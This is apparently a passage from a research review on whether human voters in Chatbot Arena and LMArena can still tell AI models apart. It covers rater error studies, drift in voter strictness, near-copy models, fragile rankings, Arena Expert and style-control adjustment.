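Arena voters can take as long as they like, which should help them, but most voters probably don't take long. Wen and colleagues estimate that a typical vote takes about a minute, a third of the time their own raters had for a passage. Arena voters have no financial incentive to be right, but they also aren't paid a fixed fee per pair, so they have less reason to rush than the crowd workers who missed the confidently stated errors.

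Writing their own prompts helps voters judge answers when they know the subject, but makes judging harder when they are asking because they don't know it. The experiments gave everyone the same kind of question, which removed most of this variation, so they probably underestimate how well the first group judges and overestimate how well the second does.

Arena voters also have the advantage of seeing where two answers disagree, whereas the raters in the RLHF study saw only one answer. This may partly explain why voters picked the right answer in 74% of the mathematics battles that had one, though those problems were also much quicker to check than a 4,000-word passage. The advantage disappears when both answers contain the same error.

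### Whether help raises the ceiling

If people miss errors because checking takes too long, an AI assistant that does some of the checking might help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on sentences from Gemini's answers. Their assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers compared nine ways of presenting its output and focused on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least sure. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone.

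Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%, and no other kind of help clearly improved it. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the assistant was right (86%, against 71.3% unaided) but worse than unaided if it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The search results and quotations alone helped when the verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did not help.

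The benefit of the quotations did not last. In a later round, people who had practised the task reached 82.7% on the full set of sentences without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made it worse. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but raters may also have improved because they spent almost twice as long on each sentence. Across assisted and unassisted raters, the pace fell from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to about 13 in the later one.

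More time does not always help people who lack the background knowledge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning an OpenAI chatbot from 2023, with about seven minutes per question. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its first answer.

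Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. However, their overall score was 73%, against 69% for the others, and that difference could be due to chance. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research a chatbot's answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A search can easily turn up material that seems to support an answer, especially if the searcher already expects it to be right.

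Written critiques have produced similar results. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In their own study, the most successful method used the assistant's verdict when the assistant was confident and a majority vote of people with quotations when it was not. This method reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The study relied on careful human raters to label which sentences were accurate, so it could not detect errors that those raters missed.

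The division worked because people were better than the assistant on the sentences that were difficult for it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment on people working with chatbots and found something similar. Part of the success seemed to come from people answering the questions they already knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions that people can answer better than the model.

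## What 1.8 million votes show about telling similar models apart

In the experiments, people missed many errors even when they had several minutes and a bonus for being right. Arena's visitors have judged steadily better models since 2023, so if people get worse at judging as models improve, the votes might show it. LMSYS's public log covers 1,799,991 battles between 129 models from 24 April 2023 to 14 August 2024.

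The log can show whether votes distinguish between models, but not whether voters chose the correct answer, because it contains no prompts or answers. It also ends before any current frontier model was released. Its newest models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and results about how people judged those models may not hold for their successors.

### Votes on models that never changed

Developers can change a model without changing its name, which makes votes from different months hard to compare. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, avoided this problem by keeping only models with a fixed version, such as dated releases of GPT-4 and models whose weights anyone can download. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. If the votes on one of these pairs shift over time, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the website.

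The researchers treated the model with the higher rating over the whole period as the stronger one in each pair. They excluded pairs with ratings less than 20 points apart and measured how often the stronger model won the decisive votes. On average, it won 66.7% of them.

This share should fall if voters get worse at telling the two models apart. Suppose the stronger model wins 665 of 1,000 decisive votes. If 200 of the 1,000 voters started guessing, their votes would split 100 to 100 instead of 133 to 67, and the stronger model's total would drop to 632. If everyone guessed, it would drop to 500.

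In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, the share's estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months. A 1.9-point fall would require about 12% of voters to switch to guessing, so any loss of judgment in 2024 was probably smaller than that.

The result for 2023 is less reassuring. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the May figure may have been high by chance. The site's first visitors may also have been more expert than later ones. Either explanation fits a single drop followed by a flat line better than a steady decline in voters' ability does.

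The flat share probably doesn't hide a decline in voters' ability to tell the models apart. It could if voters who saw no difference had stopped naming a winner, and decisive votes did become rarer, by almost two points a month in 2024. But those voters would presumably press "tie", and the share of ties stayed the same. All of the lost decisive votes went to "both are bad", which someone who was merely unsure would be unlikely to choose.

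The test could miss two changes that matter more for today's models. First, voters might switch from judging substance to judging presentation, and the stronger models' share would not change if their presentation were also more popular. Second, voters might get worse at judging difficult prompts, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu report the stronger model's share only for all prompts together. Suppose a fifth of the prompts were hard, and the stronger model's share on these fell from 60% to 50%, meaning voters could no longer tell the models apart. The overall share would fall by only 2 points, barely more than the margin of error.

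Votes on unchanged models show only whether the voters changed. A voter who judged GPT-4 against Claude 2 equally well in January and August 2024 could still be unable to judge between two much better models.

### People became harder to satisfy

The stronger model's share stayed flat, but the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month over the whole period and by 1.91 points a month in 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of all votes over the whole period. Their share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

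One way to understand this is that each voter has a minimum standard. If two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10, a voter who requires at least a 4 will pick the first, while a voter who requires a 7 will reject both. Raising the standard turns some decisive votes into "both are bad" without changing which answer the voter likes better.

Harder prompts seem to account for little of the rise. The trend was still 1.63 points a month after controlling for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, and 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single question and answer. The rise continued between changes to the website. It also appeared among models whose average answer length stayed the same, which suggests that nobody had quietly changed how those models ran.

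The same voters became stricter over time. The log identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address, and among addresses that voted over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in the next battle, so the change seems to come from long experience with better AI, on Arena or elsewhere. However, the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line over time, so anything else that grew over the same months could also be responsible.

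Chen, Zheng and Zhu can't say whether voters raised their standards or read more closely and found more faults. Closer reading would be good news for arenas, but higher standards seem more likely. Voters who read more closely should also have found the better answer more often, and the stronger model's share did not rise.

Stricter voting can make a leaderboard look as though people can no longer tell models apart, because the researchers' ratings count both kinds of tie as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model in a pair always wins 66.5% of decisive votes, but the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, about the size of the change in 2024. The stronger model's score falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead shrinks from about 82 rating points to 65, even though neither model has changed and voters who name a winner pick the stronger model as often as before.

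### Using unchanged pairs to correct the drift

A model can seem to get worse even when it hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them. A developer watching only its own model would have concluded that the model had a problem.

The increases were similar from model to model, so they can be corrected for. For example, "both are bad" votes might rise from 15% in January to 25% in June in one model's battles, and by 9 points over the same months in battles between other unchanged models. The first model took no part in those battles, so it can't have caused that 9-point rise. Subtracting 9 from the first model's 10-point rise leaves 1 point that might be due to the model itself.

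The researchers did this for each of the 18 models, leaving out that model's own battles when they estimated the drift. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still rose significantly and one now fell significantly, so the correction worked well but not perfectly. Even unchanged models receive new prompts every month, and the researchers suggest that saved pairs of answers to fixed prompts would make a stricter reference.

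This method corrects for changes in strictness, but it can't find an error that voters overlook every month, because they overlook it in the reference pairs too. Arena's Peter Gostev reported a more recent fall in "both are bad" votes, to about 9% among the top 25 models, and the same limit applies there. If voters kept raising their standards after 2024, either the models must have improved even more than the raw figure suggests or voters must be missing more of their errors. Old reference pairs would show how much the standards had moved, but not which explanation is right.

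### Near-copies of the same model

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used the full log to test whether voters have particular trouble telling apart successive versions of a model, which are often very similar. They found that votes between closely related models were more one-sided than the models' scores implied.

Meta's Llama 3 came in a version with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one with 8 billion. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger one should win 60.3% of decisive votes between the two. It won 64.7% of 7,797 votes. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the difference is too large to be luck.

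To measure such differences, Bakshi and colleagues add a multiplier, k, to the usual scoring model:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For the Llama models, the expected share of 60.3% means odds of 1.52 to 1 and log-odds of 0.42. The actual share means odds of 1.83 to 1 and log-odds of 0.61. Dividing 0.61 by 0.42 gives a multiplier of about 1.45. In Arena points, the large model had an expected lead of 73 and an actual lead of 105.

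The researchers estimated one multiplier for each kind of relationship, setting unrelated pairs to 1.

| Relationship | Pairs in the 2023–24 log | Multiplier, ties left out | Multiplier, ties as half wins | Multiplier in 2025 votes, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same developer | 119 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

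A multiplier of 1.37 raises an expected win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%, so the effect is modest for closely matched versions. The estimate for versions is also fairly uncertain (range 1.20 to 1.76) because it comes from only 17 pairs.

The last column uses the newer public votes, from April to July 2025, that Jung and colleagues used for their mathematics study. Taken together, the three multipliers clearly differ from 1, but the figure for each relationship is too uncertain to rely on by itself. The combined result suggests that the pattern was not limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

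Voters also called a tie or "both are bad" more often when the models were closely related, in 44% of battles between versions of one model compared with 35% between unrelated models. This is unsurprising because near-copies will often give equally good answers. When one answer contains a mistake, it may be easier to spot because the answers are otherwise so similar.

Both effects matter for the leaderboard. In 1,000 battles between unrelated models where the better one is expected to win 55% of the decisive votes, voters name a winner in 650, and the better model finishes 65 votes ahead. If the two models are versions of each other with the same gap in scores, voters name a winner in only 560 battles, but the better model wins 57% of those and finishes about 78 votes ahead. The extra ties cancel some of the advantage, so the multiplier drops to 1.19 when ties count as half wins.

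### Why similar wording helps voters separate models

When two models write very differently, much of the vote may depend on taste. If one answers a question about mortgages with a table and the other with a few friendly paragraphs, some voters will choose the format they prefer even if the other answer is a little more accurate. If both use a table, format can't decide the vote, so the difference in accuracy counts for more.

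Bakshi and colleagues describe this as shared noise. Each model's appeal on a given prompt is its score plus random variation, and the variations of related models tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the variation has a standard deviation of 1 for each model and the better model is 0.3 ahead. If the variations are independent, the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the better model wins about 58% of the time. With a correlation of 0.47, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.37, that standard deviation shrinks to 1.03, and the better model wins about 61% of the time with the same lead.

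The researchers then measured how alike the two answers were. They compared the words in each, giving more weight to unusual ones. To compare meaning, they used a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. They also counted headings, bullet points, bold text and other formatting.

Similarity of wording predicted one-sided votes much better than similarity of meaning. In the 2025 votes, wording improved the scoring model's fit by 66.9 on a standard statistical measure, compared with 26.8 for meaning. In a summer 2024 release that includes the answers, formatting improved the fit most, by 14.1, compared with 9.6 for wording and 2.2 for meaning. After similarity of wording was taken into account, knowing that two models were related added almost nothing in 2025, though it still added something in 2024.

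A likely reason is that two decent answers to the same question usually mean much the same thing, whichever models wrote them. Wording and layout then distinguish pairs of related models from pairs of unrelated ones much better than meaning does. This fits the mathematics votes, where people still picked a winner in more than half of the battles with two correct answers. The measure of meaning may also have been too crude to pick up the differences voters cared about, although applying it to whole answers instead of just their openings didn't help.

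These results suggest that surface features add a lot of noise when people compare unrelated models, but they don't show that people judge related models correctly. Bakshi and colleagues use the votes to decide which model is better, so a new version that wins by writing longer answers counts as better even if it makes more mistakes. The multipliers were 1.29 for versions and 1.09 for sizes on the hardest prompts, and 1.20 and 1.51 on the easiest. They don't measure skill on hard prompts, because each is relative to unrelated models on prompts of the same difficulty. If voters were twice as bad at judging every pair on hard prompts, the multipliers would stay the same.

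Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The average model moves by 2.2 points, and none moves by more than 8. The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Scores from battles with other models will make the two versions look too evenly matched, however many votes there are. About 260 decisive votes between the two versions are enough to give the win rate to within roughly 3 points.

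### Differences that are small and differences that are hidden

An even vote usually gets a simple reading, which is that the two models are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that it may also mean that voters didn't pay enough attention to find the difference. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

log-odds that A beats B = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference a person would find after considering everything relevant, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a lean towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position on the screen.

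Suppose η is zero in two comparisons. In the first, the difference between the answers, Δ, is 0.2 and voters pay full attention, so β is 1. In the second, one answer has a serious but well-hidden error, so Δ is 2 but β is only 0.1. Both comparisons give log-odds of 0.2 and a win rate of 55%. Collecting more votes would not distinguish them, because votes depend only on the product of β and Δ.

Low attention also makes votes less informative. Xing calculates that the number of votes needed to identify the better answer grows with 1/β², so a comparison that gets a tenth of the attention needs a hundred times as many votes. Doubling a website's traffic will therefore help little on the questions that are hardest to check.

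Uneven attention can put the wrong model first. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and each pair meets in 1,000 battles. A beats B by 520 to 480 and C by 550 to 450. B beats C by 700 to 300, perhaps because C's mistakes are easy to see next to B's answers. A beats both other models but has 1,070 total wins to B's 1,180. The Bradley-Terry model ranks by total wins when every pair meets equally often, so B comes first.

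Xing also analysed human votes from Arena and found more inconsistency of this kind than chance would produce, so no single set of scores can fit all the votes. The cause could be uneven attention or voters caring about different things.

Votes between near-copies are less even than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues argue that this counts against the attention account, because if attention were the problem, pairs that are hard to tell apart should produce more even votes. This is a good objection to the idea that similarity hides differences, but it doesn't refute Xing's equation, in which β can take any value for any pair. Two answers with the same layout may be easier to compare line by line, which would give near-copies more useful attention and a higher β. The multiplier k and the attention term β have the same effect in the two equations, so we can't tell from the votes which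 explanation is right.

Which account is right matters for choosing among today's leading models, though. If votes split evenly because two models are close, a developer can choose the cheaper one, but if voters are missing real differences, that choice could be a serious mistake. Researchers could test this by asking people to vote again on the same two answers with more time, sources or a reliable list of errors. If the votes stayed even, the models would probably be close. The experiments on long passages and fact-checking suggest that some differences would appear only with such help.

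### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to put a different model first. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that most helped the leader, and recalculated the scores to check that the order had changed.

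| Source of the verdicts | Verdicts removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball results | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, mostly graduate students | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two models competing for first place on Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4, and in both decisive votes, one of them lost to a far weaker model. One voter asked how to make a Python package and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. The other, a computer science student, wanted C++ projects for a CV and preferred the answer from a small model called StripedHyena-Nous-7B. GPT-5.1 rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless, but the student chose a list of chatbots and image recognition projects, which a student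 might sincerely prefer to memory allocators and compilers.

Two votes can decide first place only if the gap between the top two models is tiny. If a model has won 3,500 of 5,000 battles, removing two of its losses raises its score by about a quarter of a point. With a lead that small, the two models were effectively tied, as one might expect from two previews of the same model.

Huang and colleagues confirmed that the gap was the main reason by removing the second-placed model from the data. It then took 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second to fifth models, it took 63. The voters were the same throughout, so their skill can't explain why the ranking became harder to change.

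In the basketball results, removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes the top team, even though nobody votes on who wins a game. A fragile first place is therefore weak evidence about whether voters can recognise a good answer. Voters who always chose the longer answer would produce large and very stable gaps between models, so a stable first place doesn't prove that voters can recognise a good answer either.

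For the same reason, the difference between 2 votes and 9 is not evidence that the AI judge was more reliable than the crowd. On MT-bench, the human verdicts were more robust than the AI ones, and Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of rater. They suggest that MT-bench did well because it used expert raters and carefully chosen questions. That may have helped, but MT-bench also had only six models, with much larger gaps between some of them. Its AI verdicts were also far more robust than Arena's, even though they involved no human experts.

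The figure of two votes is also a worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. When they removed 1% of Arena's human votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 attempts. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97 of 100.

### Careless and hostile voters

Real arenas don't lose their most influential votes, but some of their voters don't read the answers. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places.

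Replacing a tenth of votes with random ones, spread evenly over the site, would shrink the gaps between models but leave their order mostly intact. A model that wins 64% of its battles against another would win 62.6% instead, and its lead would shrink from 100 points to about 89. Large changes in rank are most likely where many models have almost the same score, because a few points can be worth several places. Careless voting could also do more harm if it was common on some kinds of prompt and rare on others, because models that are good at the first kind would lose more of their advantage.

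Hostile voters need far fewer votes because they can all push in the same direction. A 2025 study by Min and colleagues found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million can significantly change the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, since another team showed that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer and vote accordingly. That team proposed logins, limits on how often a person can vote, and software that detects suspicious voting. These measures could stop someone from voting for the same model hundreds of times, but they wouldn't stop honest visitors from picking wrong answers that look right.

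## Arena Expert: votes on the hardest prompts

Overall scores can hide a decline in voters' ability to judge answers to difficult prompts, so Arena's separate rankings for those prompts are a better place to look for it. In late 2025, the gaps between leading models were wider in those rankings than in the overall ranking.

### How a prompt qualifies

Arena first ranked models on hard prompts in May 2024. For *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) had the language model Llama-3-70B check more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt that met at least six counted as hard, and about 20% did. "What is cake" met one. A request for a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce in water, with exact amounts, met six.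 Llama-3-70B only sorted the prompts, and visitors' votes still determined the ranking. Llama-3-8B was about level with an early GPT-4 across all English prompts but well below it on the hard ones.

By late 2025, about a third of prompts passed. Part of the increase probably comes from the switch from Llama-3-70B to DeepSeek-V3 as the model that sorts prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 found 60% of the hard prompts and Llama-3-70B found 49%. For both models, nearly four in five of the prompts they labeled hard were actually hard. At those rates, DeepSeek-V3 would label about a fifth more prompts as hard than Llama-3-70B would from the same set of questions.

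Arena Expert, which opened on 5 November 2025, is much stricter. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each prompt probably reflects how an expert in the field would think and frame a question. Only 5.5% of prompts pass. About three in ten of these, typically advanced questions outside technical fields, don't count as hard under the older criteria. One describes a rail incident in which a track crew reported "Clear on Main", meaning they were still on the main line, and a controller then sent a train down it. A question about algae in an aquarium counts as hard but not expert.

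### Expert prompts and expert voters

LMArena infers expertise from the prompt alone and does not check who wrote it. It expects the labels to be noisier than those of human specialists. One prompt that qualified was a request to explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist. An economist could have written that, but so could a student, who would be much less likely to notice a gap in the proof.

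Scale Labs, whose parent company runs a rival arena, studied its own chat users and sorted them into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés. This is more direct evidence of a user's expertise, although users may still ask about other fields, such as a lawyer asking about medicine.

Even a real expert's ability to judge depends on why they are asking. Another expert prompt describes an infinite binary tree in which each node is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. It asks for the p that gives an even chance of an infinite downward path with at most one 1. The solution takes two linked equations, one for paths made only of 0s and one for paths with a single 1, which give a p of about 0.5306. A visitor who had already solved the problem and was testing the models could reject a wrong answer immediately, and could easily catch a guess because the prompt asks for ten decimal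 places. Someone who needed the answer would have to trust the derivation or redo it.

### Wider gaps from the same number of votes

Scores based on few votes scatter more by chance, so a small category can seem to separate models well when it doesn't. To rule this out, LMArena drew 20 random samples from the overall votes and 20 from the hard-prompt votes, each as large as the expert set. In these samples, the top 30 models spanned an average of 56 points overall and 66 on hard prompts, compared with 84 in the expert set. A 56-point gap gives the first model an expected win rate of 58% against the thirtieth, and an 84-point gap gives it 62%.

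If many voters had been guessing on expert prompts, the gaps should have been narrower. For example, if half of the voters behind that 62% had tossed a coin, the win rate would have dropped to 56% and the gap to about 41 points. The wider gaps are therefore good evidence that voters could still separate the leading models of 2025 on difficult prompts.

This is weaker evidence about the most difficult prompts. Removing greetings and simple questions, which nearly every model handles well, could widen the gaps between models even if voters are no better at judging answers to the remaining prompts. Expert prompts also vary in difficulty. If voters could follow the answers about Kakutani's theorem but not those about the binary tree, the average might still look good.

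### Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1

A month after the launch, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. The scores already include style control. Its most striking example is two models that scored almost the same on general prompts.

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Opus's lead | Expected share of wins for Opus |
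|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | −5 | 49% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | +105 | 65% |

Opus was very probably ahead on expert prompts, although LMArena gives no margins of error for these scores. In its expert ranking from the launch, the widest margin among the top 30 was ±36 points. If both models had margins that wide, Opus's lead would be 105 points, give or take about 51, and its share of wins would be between 58% and 71%.

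The size of the lead is less certain, because LMArena chose this pair to illustrate a contrast. Opus 4.5's 85-point gain from the general to the expert ranking was the largest of 139 changes, so luck probably contributed to it. The figures are also for the versions without extended reasoning. Averaged over each model's versions, Opus 4.5 gained 69 points and Grok 4.1 lost 8, which reduces the difference between their changes from 110 points to 77.

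Later votes show a similar pattern. On 22 November 2026, Opus 4.5 was 54th and Grok 4.1 was 69th in Arena's overall text ranking (Arena, 2026). For prompts about software, Opus 4.5 was 45th and Grok 4.1 was 87th.

### Models that reason before answering

LMArena also compared "thinking" (reasoning) models with the rest. The median change from general to expert prompts was +15 points for the 42 thinking models and −9 for the 97 others. Extra reasoning should help most on problems with several steps, so we would expect roughly this result if voters noticed better answers.

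But the two groups differ in other ways, including age and size. Google's small open Gemma models, for instance, lost 33 to 70 points. Comparing two versions of the same model is fairer. Seven models had both versions in the expert top 30 at launch, and LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) has hard-prompt scores for the same pairs from 16 October.

| Model | Thinking version's lead on hard prompts | Thinking version's lead on expert prompts |
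|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +21 | +28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +20 | +24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +15 | +15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | +17 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5 | +2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | −29 | +17 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −32 | +1 |

The thinking versions of the Claude and DeepSeek models have much the same lead on hard and expert prompts. The thinking versions of the two Qwen models did much better on expert prompts than on hard ones, but the leads on expert prompts have margins of error of more than 30 points, so part of that difference could be chance. Reasoning's advantage didn't consistently grow from hard to expert prompts. This comparison doesn't show how much more reasoning helps on these prompts than on everyday ones, where most of its advantage may already appear.

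### Whether better answers explain the gaps

Wide gaps between models' scores show that the votes separate the models, but not that the votes accurately measure answer quality. People who ask expert questions may share a preference for dense answers that use technical terms and omit pleasantries. A model that writes this way would win consistently even if its answers were no more accurate, and style control for length and formatting would not remove all of that advantage.

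Correctness alone is unlikely to explain Opus's lead. A 65% share of wins is a margin of about 29 percentage points. If voters again chose the right answer 74% of the time when only one was right, the formula for the mathematics votes implies that Opus's accuracy on the expert prompts would have to be 61 percentage points higher than Grok's to produce that margin. Even if voters never made a mistake, it would have to be 29 points higher.

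The rest isn't necessarily a matter of taste. Two answers about the rail incident could both be correct while only one explains why the controller misread a phrase the crew had used properly. A rail engineer would have good reason to prefer that answer, but a count of right and wrong answers wouldn't show the difference.

LMArena compares Arena Expert with one outside benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval, which covers professional tasks and relies on annotations by human experts. Excluding two models that LMArena tested with different settings, GDPval ranks Claude Opus 4.1 first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. Arena Expert has the same order except that Gemini is ahead of GPT-5, so the two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs. A random ordering of the five models would agree with GDPval on at least nine pairs about 4% of the time.

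But that result uses the thinking version of Opus 4.1, and LMArena doesn't know which version GDPval tested. With the non-thinking version, the rankings agree on only seven pairs, and random orders would agree on at least that many about 24% of the time. The scores of Gemini, GPT-5 and the non-thinking Opus are also within five points of one another, so their order on Arena Expert is largely luck.

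GPT-4o's scores are better evidence. On hard prompts in October 2025, the version used in ChatGPT scored 1448, one point below GPT-5 with high reasoning. On expert prompts, GPT-5 scored 1461, while that version of GPT-4o fell outside the top 30, at least 38 points behind. GDPval also places GPT-4o well below GPT-5, though OpenAI may have tested a different version. The votes on expert prompts therefore match the specialists' assessment more closely than the votes on hard prompts do. But GDPval also depends on human judgment, so some of the agreement could come from a taste that professionals share.

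Having specialists re-grade a sample of the votes would test this more directly. Berkeley experts re-judged 320 battles in 2024, but those were between much weaker models, and the mathematics study covered mostly easier problems. The 5,000 expert conversations that LMArena released with the launch would be a natural place to start. If exactly one of the two answers is right in 23% of battles with a checkable answer, as in the mathematics data, specialists would need to mark about 1,300 such battles to find 300 with one right answer. That would be enough to estimate how often voters choose correctly to within about five percentage points. If they did so only about 50% of the time, something other than correctness would have to explain the wide gaps.

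### Spreads and margins of error

Each Arena Expert vote provides more information than a hard-prompt vote, but there are about six times as many hard-prompt votes. The number of votes needed to separate two models falls with the square of the gap between them. The expert spread is 1.27 times the hard-prompt spread, so one expert vote is worth roughly 1.6 hard-prompt votes.

The older category, hard prompts, can therefore give a clearer result for a given pair of models. On hard prompts, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by 35 points, with a margin of error of about 10. On expert prompts, it led by 23 points, with a margin of error of about 24, so the two could have been level. New models have especially few votes, which makes their margins wider. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's reweighting of battles widens the margins further.

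The next table compares the top ten models in several rankings. The first row comes from a version of the general ranking in which LMArena gave eight occupational categories equal weight.

| Ranking | Scores, first to tenth | Gap | Expected share of wins for first over tenth | Margins of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight occupations, November 2025 | 1450–1435 | 15 | 52% | ±5 to ±14 |
| Hard prompts, October 2025 | 1484–1445 | 39 | 56% | ±6 to ±11 |
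| Expert prompts, November 2025 | 1501–1444 | 57 | 58% | ±12 to ±36 |
| All prompts, November 2026 | 1527–1501 | 26 | 54% | Not listed |
| Software prompts, November 2026 | 1549–1531 | 18 | 53% | Not listed |

The 57-point gap on expert prompts is partly noise. The median margin of error in that top ten is about ±18 points, and ten equally good models with margins that size would typically spread over 28 points by chance. LMArena's equal-sized samples allow a better comparison of the categories.

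The gap at the top also depends heavily on recent releases. In an unofficial copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) for 5 December, the top nine models overall spanned 43 points, soon after Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had joined the site. Voters can't have become so much more discerning in a month, and the narrower gap of November 2026 likewise doesn't show that they have become worse at judging. The leading places are also more crowded, because the list has grown to 427 entries and six of the top ten are versions of Claude.

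Technical prompts don't always spread models out. The top ten models in the software ranking are closer together than those in the overall ranking. The leading models' code may mostly work, or visitors may not run it for long enough to find the differences.

Some newer models also score about the same as older ones. In the overall ranking for November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1507 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1503 in its high-reasoning setting, which gives the newer model an expected win rate of 50.6% against the older one. On software prompts, the older model is three points ahead. The newer model may be no better at what people ask on Arena, or it may be better in ways they don't notice. Comparing the two on expert prompts would help show which is true, and Arena has published its leaderboard history since April 2026 as a public dataset, sorted by date and category.

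## Length, formatting and tone in arena votes

The Arena Expert scores already include style control, so length and formatting should explain little of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. But the adjustment corrects only for the features it measures, and it may also remove some real differences in quality.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method to explain why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. It records four things about each answer: its length in tokens (pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each of these features, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

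(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this gives 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales the results so that 1 stands for one standard deviation across all battles, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + w₁ × length + w₂ × headers + w₃ × bold + w₄ × lists

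The regression estimates the scores and the four weights together. It can separate them because the length of a model's answers varies between battles. If models win more often when their answer is the longer one, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The adjusted score excludes these effects and predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

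In August 2024, the weight for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% better odds of winning. In an otherwise even match, it would win about 56% of the time. The weights for lists, headers and bold were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, each worth less than one percentage point in an even match.

If model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, its log-odds of winning are 0.405. If A's answers are also usually one standard deviation longer, subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a 54% win rate. A's lead then shrinks from about 70 rating points to 27.

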